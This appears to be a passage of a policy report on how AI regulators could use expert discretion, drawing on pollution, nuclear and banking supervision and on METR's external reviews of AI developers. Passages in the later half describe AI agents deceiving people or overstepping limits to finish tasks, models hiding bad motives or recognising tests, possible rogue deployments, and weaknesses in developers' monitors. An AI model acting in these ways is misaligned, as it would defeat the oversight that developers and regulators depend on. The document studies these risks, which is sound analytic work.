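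Baig and colleagues took pairs of proposals on the same question and checked whether researchers who had not discussed them with each other preferred the same one. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

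Overall, the researchers did no better than a coin toss. Discussion helped only when a researcher was strongly confident afterwards, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons. The paper's main figure for human performance, 77 per cent, comes from 92 pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a confident researcher had seen a clear difference in quality. It shows that specialists often agree on clear cases, but an agency would also have to judge some unclear ones.

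In 28 per cent of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, somebody had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or it was unclear how closely it should answer the question. In another 9 per cent, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. A regulator could probably settle many of these by giving specialists more time and better documents. But rereading the proposal would not resolve the 23 per cent in which the researchers held different beliefs about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21 per cent in which they gave different weights to importance, practicality and novelty.

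In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the conversation, whereas a supervisor could spend weeks on a serious incident. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may also have been closer in quality, and harder to tell apart, than the cases a regulator sees. Judging a research idea is also a different task from judging a safety measure. The results are therefore weak evidence that supervisors would do badly, but good evidence that an agency should test how well its supervisors agree before it relies on any one of them.

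The study found a link between strong confidence and agreement, but it did not measure accuracy. Its finding is therefore consistent with Kahneman and Klein, who say that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. All ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field, and people with similar training can confidently make the same mistakes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Measuring experts' accuracy requires comparing their predictions with what happened. In the best-known attempt, the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events for about 15 years. Kahneman and Klein report that these highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-range political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. They attribute this more to the task than to the experts, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone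 to forecast.

Experts estimating the risk of AI catastrophe also have no past cases to learn from, and a distinguished career does not guarantee accuracy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts chosen for their experience and publications. Almost all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85 per cent had produced at least three substantial pieces of work. These criteria are a sensible way to find well-informed people, but they do not require anyone to have made a correct prediction.

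Waiting for verifiers to build up a track record would not help much in judging their estimates of catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, one verifier put the chance of disaster from a model at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000. Suppose five developers each release two such models a year for ten years, and each verifier's estimate applies to all 100 models. The chance of no disaster in those ten years is 37 per cent if the first verifier is right and 90 per cent if the second is. Ten years without a disaster would favour the second verifier's estimate by only about 2.5 to 1, and the models would have changed completely in the meantime.

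Short-term forecasts are much easier to check. Before each release, a supervisor could write down the chance that users will get past a particular safeguard within 90 days. The agency would score her by squared error, so a forecast of 80 per cent would score 0.04 if users succeeded and 0.64 if they failed. After about 50 forecasts, the agency would have a reasonable idea of whose opinions on safeguards to trust.

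Success at such forecasts would give officials a better reason than her job title to listen to her about the next release. It would not show that she could also estimate the chance of a catastrophe, since skill at one task often doesn't carry over to another. Making the forecasts would also give her the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein say experts need to improve.

### Telling who is an expert

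Officials without technical training first have to decide which experts to hire. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that outsiders can look at how well each expert argues against rivals, whether other experts agree, how accurate each has been in the past and whether any has a conflict of interest. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that at the frontier of AI these criteria "lose their referent", meaning that what they refer to no longer exists. The most capable system has no community of equals to challenge it, and its record comes largely from tests that it can learn to game.

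The expert in this argument is the AI system, whereas human specialists have rivals who criticise their work in public. Goldman's other tests currently work less well for human specialists. *TASTE* found little agreement, and few supervisors could yet show a record of scored forecasts. Conflicts of interest are common, and they affect researchers whose funding depends on AI seeming dangerous as well as people with ties to developers. But a government can improve on all of this, for example by publishing forecasts and requiring specialists to declare their interests.

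Rost's argument matters more if supervisors start to rely on AI models. They may have little choice, because no team of 20 people could read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic had to search. If a model flags a log in which another model used somebody's password, a supervisor can open the log and check, but she cannot easily check the millions of logs that the model did not flag. Supervisors could plant known incidents among the logs and count how many the model finds. This would give the model a track record that did not come from its developer, although a capable model might recognise the planted cases.

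Models from different companies could also check one another, which would restore something like Goldman's rival experts. Their disagreements would be informative, but their agreement would be less so if they had learned from mostly the same data, because they might make the same mistakes.

Such checks work less well for open-ended questions, such as whether a safety plan is good enough. Baig and colleagues found that the best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the confident researchers 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. An agency that replaced its specialists with these models would get quicker answers but have little reason to trust those answers on open-ended questions.

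## What banking, nuclear power and pollution control show

A supervisor who judges evidence well may still look for it in the wrong place. Supporters of discretion think she will choose better places to look than a fixed procedure would specify, because she can follow up a rumour or an odd answer. If they are right, she might find evidence that no form required, such as an engineer's note about a borrowed password. Nobody has tested this in AI, but regulators of factories, reactors and banks have used discretion for decades.

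### Inspections assigned by lottery

The pollution regulator in Gujarat, which took part in the experiment on auditors, also let researchers test its own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had visited each factory about 1.2 times on average. The experiment began in August 2009 and covered 960 factories, half of them in the group with extra inspections. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which group a factory belonged to.

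At the end of the study, the researchers measured pollution themselves and did not show the readings to the regulator. The supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* gives the results at several multiples of the legal limit.

| Pollution reading | Share of readings at factories with ordinary inspections | Change with extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 percentage points |
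| Below twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 |
| Below five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 |
| Below ten times the limit | 97.5% | 0.0 |

Only the change in the top row was statistically significant, and only by a lenient test. Some factories just over the limit cut their pollution enough to meet it, while the dirtiest polluted as much as before. The researchers also had the regulator send some factories a letter reminding them of the limits, but the letters had no significant effect.

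Most factories already owned equipment that would have cut their pollution sharply, but running it cost money. The regulator's main punishment was to close a factory or cut off its water or electricity, and it mostly reserved this for the worst polluters. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, says an average factory would have escaped punishment even if inspectors had come every day. It compares the system to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred.

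The random visits found many more factories moderately over the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit, because the regulator was already visiting those. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of all factories less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to pollute most ten times a year.

Duflo and colleagues modelled a regulator that sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most, in order to separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of choosing them at random. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. This is the best evidence that letting officials choose where to inspect is useful, but it comes from a simulation, because no group of factories received extra inspections that the regulator had chosen.

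### What the officials knew

A regulator could get part of this benefit from a rule, such as monthly inspections of any factory whose last reading was more than five times the limit. The experiment compared discretion with a lottery, not with a sensible formula, and formulas have often beaten experts at prediction.

But the officials seem to have known things that their own readings did not show. In the year after the experiment, factories that the researchers had secretly measured at five times the limit or more received about 0.67 more inspections than factories within the limit. The average was 1.4 inspections. In the supplement, the general link between hidden pollution and later visits was just as strong after allowing for the regulator's own recent readings, although the estimates are imprecise. The officials may have been using soft information, such as neighbours' complaints or something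 an inspector noticed at the gate, which a formula based only on past readings would have missed.

The same officials still had a poor idea of how much each factory polluted. According to Microeconomic Insights, they were judging a whole year from a couple of visits of about half an hour each. Judgement that does three times as well as random selection may still do poorly. Suppose a supervisor who opens a developer's logs at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the borrowed password. If her judgement triples that chance, she will still miss it 94 per cent of the time.

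The researchers therefore recommend better information as well as discretion. Continuous monitors could send pollution readings straight to the regulator, which could then replace rare, severe punishments with milder and more certain ones. In India even this reform might need new legislation, because the existing limits refer to measurements that inspectors take in person. An AI regulator could similarly require an automatic count of the times a model used an account nobody had assigned to it. The supervisor could use this standard report to decide which logs to read.

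Random rechecks worked well in the auditor experiment, where every recheck mattered to the auditors because they lost pay if their readings were inaccurate. But random inspections had only a weak effect on factories, most of which had little to fear from them. Random checks at an AI developer would probably also achieve little if the regulator reacted only to catastrophes.

Choosing inspections by lottery also shows officials what they have been missing, a benefit the threefold estimate leaves out. In Gujarat, for example, the extra visits found many moderate violators. A regulator that inspects only the companies it suspects will find it hard to learn that its suspicions are misplaced.

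### From grades to indicators at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has rated nuclear power stations since the 1970s, when it gave them letter grades. The lowest possible grade was a C, for acceptable performance, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that follows nuclear safety. Three Mile Island had B grades before its reactor partly melted in 1979.

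The NRC then introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, in which officials rated plants, relying heavily on their own judgement. According to the NRC, the resulting reports came out only every 12 to 24 months. The NRC suspended the assessments in late 1998 and replaced them in April 2000 with the Reactor Oversight Process, which it applied to all 103 operating reactors.

The new process divides safety into seven "cornerstones" (NRC, 2000), such as emergency planning and the condition of the barriers that hold in radiation. For each cornerstone, the company reports figures on a fixed set of indicators, and inspectors record what they find. Each indicator and finding gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* explains that the NRC reviews the colours every quarter and uses them to place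 each reactor in one of five columns, with more oversight for reactors further to the right. The process therefore combines standard reports with specialist inspection, and uses a rule to set the level of oversight.

In NRC's *Revised Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety gave the main reasons for the change: the new system made assessments and actions more objective, predictable and understandable, for the public as well as the industry. Porter's account of distrusted officials would predict these reasons. They do not include a claim that indicators would find more problems than the old reviews had. The NRC did, however, tell local officials in Florida that the new process was quicker and concentrated on the greatest risks.

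An outside panel that reviewed the process's first year for the NRC (2001) called it a notable improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, often a critic of the NRC, agreed that it was better than its predecessor. The group (2011) cites the Palo Verde plant as an example of the process at its best, because warnings mounted there until the owner reversed a decline in safety.

Most of the specialist judgement comes from *resident inspectors*, NRC officials who work at one plant full-time. They walk round the site, watch tests and maintenance, and read the reports that company staff file when something goes wrong. They discuss the plant regularly with their regional office, which can send specialists. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio normally had two resident inspectors. Few regulators have come closer to the continuous presence that supporters of AI supervision want.

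### The hole at Davis-Besse

The fuel in a reactor like the one at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel under a lid. The water inside contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, and if one cracks, water escapes and leaves the acid behind. Dry boric acid does little damage, but a wet solution can eat through several inches of carbon steel in a year.

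On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on a nuclear reactor saw it tip sideways, although more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Acid had eaten through the steel beside the nozzle, leaving only a stainless steel lining that was less than a third of an inch thick and not designed to hold the pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that the lining had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst and the back-up systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

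The leak had gone on for years, and there were plenty of signs of it. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, which an agency team completed in September 2002, lists many of them.

| Sign | What people at the plant saw |
|---|---|
| Boric acid on the air coolers | Staff had to clean the coolers 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002 |
| Clogged filters on the radiation monitors | Staff had changed the filters monthly, but from late 1998 they sometimes had to do so daily |
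| Rust in the filters | A laboratory said in 1999 that it probably came from a very small steam leak |
| Boric acid on the reactor lid | Staff found it at three refuellings in a row; in 2000 there were about 15 gallons, red-brown in colour |

The senior resident inspector knew in spring 2000 that there was acid on the reactor lid, but he did not investigate or tell his supervisor. He later said he remembered white crystals and had not thought the amount significant. He had reviewed the company's programme for controlling this kind of corrosion the year before, thought well of it, and expected the company to deal with the deposits.

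Other inspectors missed chances too. One examined a weld on the lid in the same week that the company filmed the deposits, and did not recall seeing anything unusual. In early 2001, a team came to check how the company handled problems reported by its own staff. Staff filed thousands of reports a year, so the team chose which to review from one-line summaries. The summary of the most important report mentioned boric acid but not its colour or quantity, and the team did not pick that report.

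The indicators did not help reveal the problem. The company had to report unexplained water leakage from the reactor system, but the indicator stayed green up to half a gallon a minute. From mid-1999 the leak was between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute. In April 2002, a month after workers found the hole, the NRC held a public meeting on Davis-Besse's performance over the previous year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC still rated the plant highly.

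### What the inquiries blamed

The NRC's task force concluded that the agency, the company and the industry could have prevented the damage. All three had failed to learn from leaks elsewhere. The company had put production first and treated the symptoms of the leak instead of looking for the source. Its engineering staff had shrunk by 44 per cent in ten years. The NRC had failed to put together the information it already had. Its resident inspectors had most or all of that information by spring 2000.

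GAO reached similar conclusions. The inspectors had not understood what the signs meant, so they had not reported them fully. The NRC also considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions. Staffing problems weakened oversight further. In early 1998 the regional official who oversaw Davis-Besse was also responsible for a troubled plant at Clinton, and for about a year from November 1998 Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. In the Gujarat model, a regulator that knows little does best to concentrate on its main suspects, and Davis-Besse received too little scrutiny because the NRC did not consider it one.

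This case weakens the argument for discretion. The inspectors had access, time on site and freedom to ask questions, yet they did not ask where the rust came from. With a checklist, they might have asked. The NRC wrote an inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion in 1991 but left it optional. Inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it for lack of use in September 2001, six months before workers found the hole.

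The case gives little support to fixed indicators either. Tests had shown that acid could cause severe corrosion at leak rates too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly, so a lower threshold might not have been enough. The earlier, more judgement-based reviews had also praised the plant, which makes it hard to blame the move to indicators. The move may still have done some harm, because it began during the 2000 refuelling, when the resident inspectors were busy learning the new system. One of them told the task force he thought the new programme did not cover problems such as clogged filters, although the task force thought it did.

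Workers eventually found the hole because of a standard request that depended on expert judgement. In 2001, workers at another plant, Oconee, discovered dangerous cracks in its nozzles. Specialists recognised that similar plants might have them too, and the NRC asked all of those plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they did not need to. Even a good supervisor working alone at Davis-Besse would probably not have seen that pattern.

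FirstEnergy wanted to keep the plant running until a planned shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut it down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. GAO could not tell whether that decision was reasonable, because the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant and had borrowed guidance meant for licence changes. The NRC did not explain the decision in writing for more than a year. It also underestimated the risk, and even its estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. A clear rule about that level might have forced the plant to shut down sooner.

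The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. By 2004 the NRC had tightened its rules on examining reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion. GAO also wanted the NRC to find better ways to spot declining safety early and to write guidance on when to shut down a plant, but the NRC disagreed with both suggestions.

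### Whether supervision makes banks safer

A near-miss can show how supervision fails, but not how often it succeeds. Banking is more useful for measuring success, because there are thousands of banks and supervisors give some much more attention than others. But they spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with the rest would make supervision look harmful.

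Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found a way round this in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each get extra attention. A bank that ranks near the top of a district with few large banks might rank much lower in New York. Hirtle and her colleagues used supervisors' time records to confirm that top-ranked banks received more hours of attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. They then matched the top-ranked banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts.

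The banks that received more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This last finding matters for AI because the most common objection to supervision is that it holds companies back. However, being the largest bank in a district might also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to supervision, and matching cannot rule them all out.

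*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, examines what happened when supervision of savings and loan associations, which mainly financed homes, suddenly weakened. In 1983 the office that supervised the associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, for reasons unrelated to their condition. Most of its supervisory staff did not go, and examinations became much less frequent. The associations then took more risk than comparable institutions whose supervisors had not moved. The region's oil economy makes fair comparisons difficult, but the result is consistent with that of the later study, which used a quite different method.

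Together, the two studies are good evidence that supervision can reduce risk. But they measure how much supervision a bank received, not how much freedom its supervisors had. An examiner who spends 1,000 extra hours at a bank might use them to follow hunches or to work through a longer checklist. Both studies also concern risks that bank examiners had seen many times.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had a strong reason to take their money out at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

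Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Unlike the inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the bank's supervisors had recognised many of the problems. In late 2021 they criticised its preparations for a sudden loss of funds, and in 2022 they criticised its board and risk management. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

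The supervisors were slow to take more forceful action. They lowered the bank's rating in the summer of 2022 and began preparing an enforcement agreement, but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed. They were even slower to act on interest-rate risk, which caused most of the damage. The bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on that risk. In 2022 it changed the assumptions in its model, which reduced the measured risk even though the bank had not sold any bonds.

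Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first. It also said that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not made it fix the problems they did find. They had the legal power to act sooner but had become reluctant to use it. The review attributed these failures partly to a change in policy and culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

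This failure differs from the one at Davis-Besse. Giving supervisors more access would not have prevented it, but a rule might have. For example, a law could bar a bank from growing if a serious finding is still open after six months, until the bank fixes the problem. Supervisors would still use their judgement to identify the problem, but they would not have to argue about whether to escalate it. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from releasing its next major model while a serious finding on the last one remained open. But supervisors might respond to such rules by calling fewer findings serious.

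### Limits on bank examiners

American bank regulators have moved to narrow examiners' discretion since 2025. That year, the three main federal agencies stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity about a customer or line of business would harm the bank. Banks and Republican politicians had complained that examiners used this vague idea to push banks into dropping lawful customers.

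In October 2025 two of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a wider change. It would define an "unsafe or unsound practice", the broad legal phrase that underpins much bank supervision, as one that was likely to cause material financial harm or had already done so. Examiners would also need to point to potential material harm, or to a breach of the law, before issuing a matter requiring attention. In principles published that November, the Federal Reserve similarly told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on processes and paperwork.

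Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, argued that attention to paperwork distracts examiners from the risks that cause banks to fail. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports her view. Many of the 31 findings against the bank concerned governance and controls, and the finding on interest rates came only months before the bank failed. Barr drew the opposite lesson, warning that weak management usually comes before financial losses and that examiners who wait for the losses will act too late.

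Both could be right about the same bank. Its examiners might have done better with fewer findings and more power to enforce each one. The proposed test is riskier when a bank has poor controls but its accounts still look healthy, because the harm is harder to show. It would be riskier still in AI. Bank examiners who can no longer criticise a bank's processes can still examine its capital and loans, but AI supervisors have no equivalent measure of safety and rely heavily on examining a developer's processes. If they had to show likely material harm before objecting to the borrowed password, they would probably have to let it pass. California's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes it.

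### What carries over to AI

The evidence for discretion is strongest where researchers could check whether officials' judgements were right. In Gujarat, researchers took their own pollution readings and found out whether officials had been visiting the right factories. Banks fail often enough for researchers to compare supervisors' opinions with what happened. Neither check is possible for AI catastrophes, so the threefold estimate from Gujarat is almost no evidence of whether an AI supervisor would find the most dangerous problems.

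Nuclear power looks like a closer match, since its worst accidents are also rare. But the NRC had an advantage at Davis-Besse that AI regulators lack. Engineers had known for decades that boric acid corrodes steel, and the industry had described this kind of damage in 1993, although it thought plants would notice a leak in time, so the inspectors needed to recognise a known danger. An AI supervisor reading about the borrowed password may be looking at a warning sign like rust in a filter, or at something minor, and no laboratory can yet distinguish between the two.

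The lessons about organisation depend less on the science. Inspectors at Davis-Besse trusted a company with a good reputation, read short summaries and did not pass on what they saw. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank found problems but took months to act on them. An AI agency could easily repeat all these mistakes, and it can guard against them without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. For instance, it could set a minimum number of inspections even for well-regarded developers, or require supervisors to report any warning sign they cannot explain.

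Smaller incidents also resemble pollution more than catastrophes do. There are few frontier developers but many logs, so an agency could run its own version of the Gujarat experiment. Supervisors might choose 1,000 logs to read, and the agency might draw another 1,000 at random. If 3 per cent of the chosen logs and 1 per cent of the random ones contained an unauthorised action, supervisors would find about 30 cases in the first batch and 10 in the second, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. A third batch, chosen by a formula, would provide the comparison that was missing in Gujarat. The results would cover only misconduct that a reader can recognise by reading the log.

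## Specialists working inside AI developers by agreement

Nobody has yet run that experiment at an AI developer. Outside specialists whom developers admit by contract are best placed to try it. Most of the published evidence about them comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though developers give it free access to their models.

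Until recently, outsiders worked on strict terms. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* quoted from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and anything an unreleased model produced in a test was confidential. OpenAI offered to pay every tester regardless of the results, and some declined payment. Much of this work was testing a single model before its release, as METR later did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers doing this can learn a lot about the model but very little about the company.

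### A review of Anthropic's argument

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions taken on their own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. It then asked METR to criticise the argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined three claims about Opus 4 that the report's argument depended on. METR saw an internal Anthropic team's critique, samples of test data and the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public.

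| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | METR's main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Agreed | With very expensive tools, it might manage some hour-long software tasks |
| On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks | Mostly agreed | It might hide a bad motive without having to reason about it |
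| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | Mostly agreed | It might recognise tests without writing that it had, so good behaviour in tests proves less |

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it gave less weight than Anthropic did to the model's good behaviour in tests. It was reassured mainly by the model's limited abilities and by experience with earlier models.

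Private evidence strengthened METR's doubts. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. If a company penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may keep cheating but stop writing about it. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR cited the pressure as a reason to doubt the second claim.

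METR's checklist was a kind of standard form, similar to one it had used with OpenAI. Anthropic's first answer was wrong, though apparently honest. A form alone would have recorded that answer, but somebody asked a follow-up question, which revealed the mistake.

A standard report would still have given officials the right overall conclusion, but it would not have shown them which part of the argument was weak. They would need to know this when the next model arrived, because Anthropic might no longer be able to argue that the model's abilities were limited.

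METR also had to take much on trust. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into each new model. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR thought the redactions in Anthropic's own report were reasonable.

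The process improved that report before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the original problems.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

METR was more critical of Anthropic's next argument. In February 2026 the company said there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the results no longer showed its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

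METR obtained the questionnaire, which Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 people had put the chance at 45 per cent or at 1 per cent.

Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then counted all five as believing that the model fell short. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but had only summaries of them. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, which may have influenced their answers.

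METR (2026) said that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. If a reporting rule had required only the survey's result, officials would have learned that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold.

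### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored it. Kwon and Casper say regulators lack this kind of information.

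METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop. It expected this to change within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests of agents doing anything extreme to gain long-term power. On this evidence, an incident like the borrowed password would be fairly ordinary at a frontier developer.

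The four companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but each could redact or anonymise its own private information. A company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of that information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An official reading the report would learn that rogue deployments were plausible, but not which company was least prepared for one.

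METR's next major investigation, with Redwood Research, was into the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

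OpenAI redacted some private information, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing its comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had, but said the risk of deterring other companies from inviting outsiders after an accident had affected how they wrote the report.

METR staff have also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and METR (2026) says they found new weaknesses at both companies.

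### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". But The Indian Express's sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

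Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

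Only METR has this level of access, the highest of three. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons.

It is too early to judge the embedded team's work. A separate METR study, which began earlier and was published on 5 November, gives some idea of what deep access can reveal. It concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then, and said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point.

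METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Its main evidence included a set of test scores, some of them from three unreleased models.

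Staff who used the best internal model also said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR had warned in May that people judge such effects poorly, so the test scores are probably better evidence.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends partly on the 80 per cent figure. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI has fitted 1.8 years of progress into one, slightly below the threshold. A small increase in either estimate would put the company over it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

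Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Those are good reasons to keep the details from the public, but not from a government official bound by secrecy. The arrangement gives no official a right to see them.

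A reporting rule could have produced part of this evidence. If every developer had to submit test scores for its unreleased models each quarter, officials could see progress speeding up without placing specialists inside the companies. But estimating how much of the speed-up came from AI took interviews and a good deal of judgement.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. The terms differ by group.

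| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study depends on agreeing its scope |
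| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee has told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

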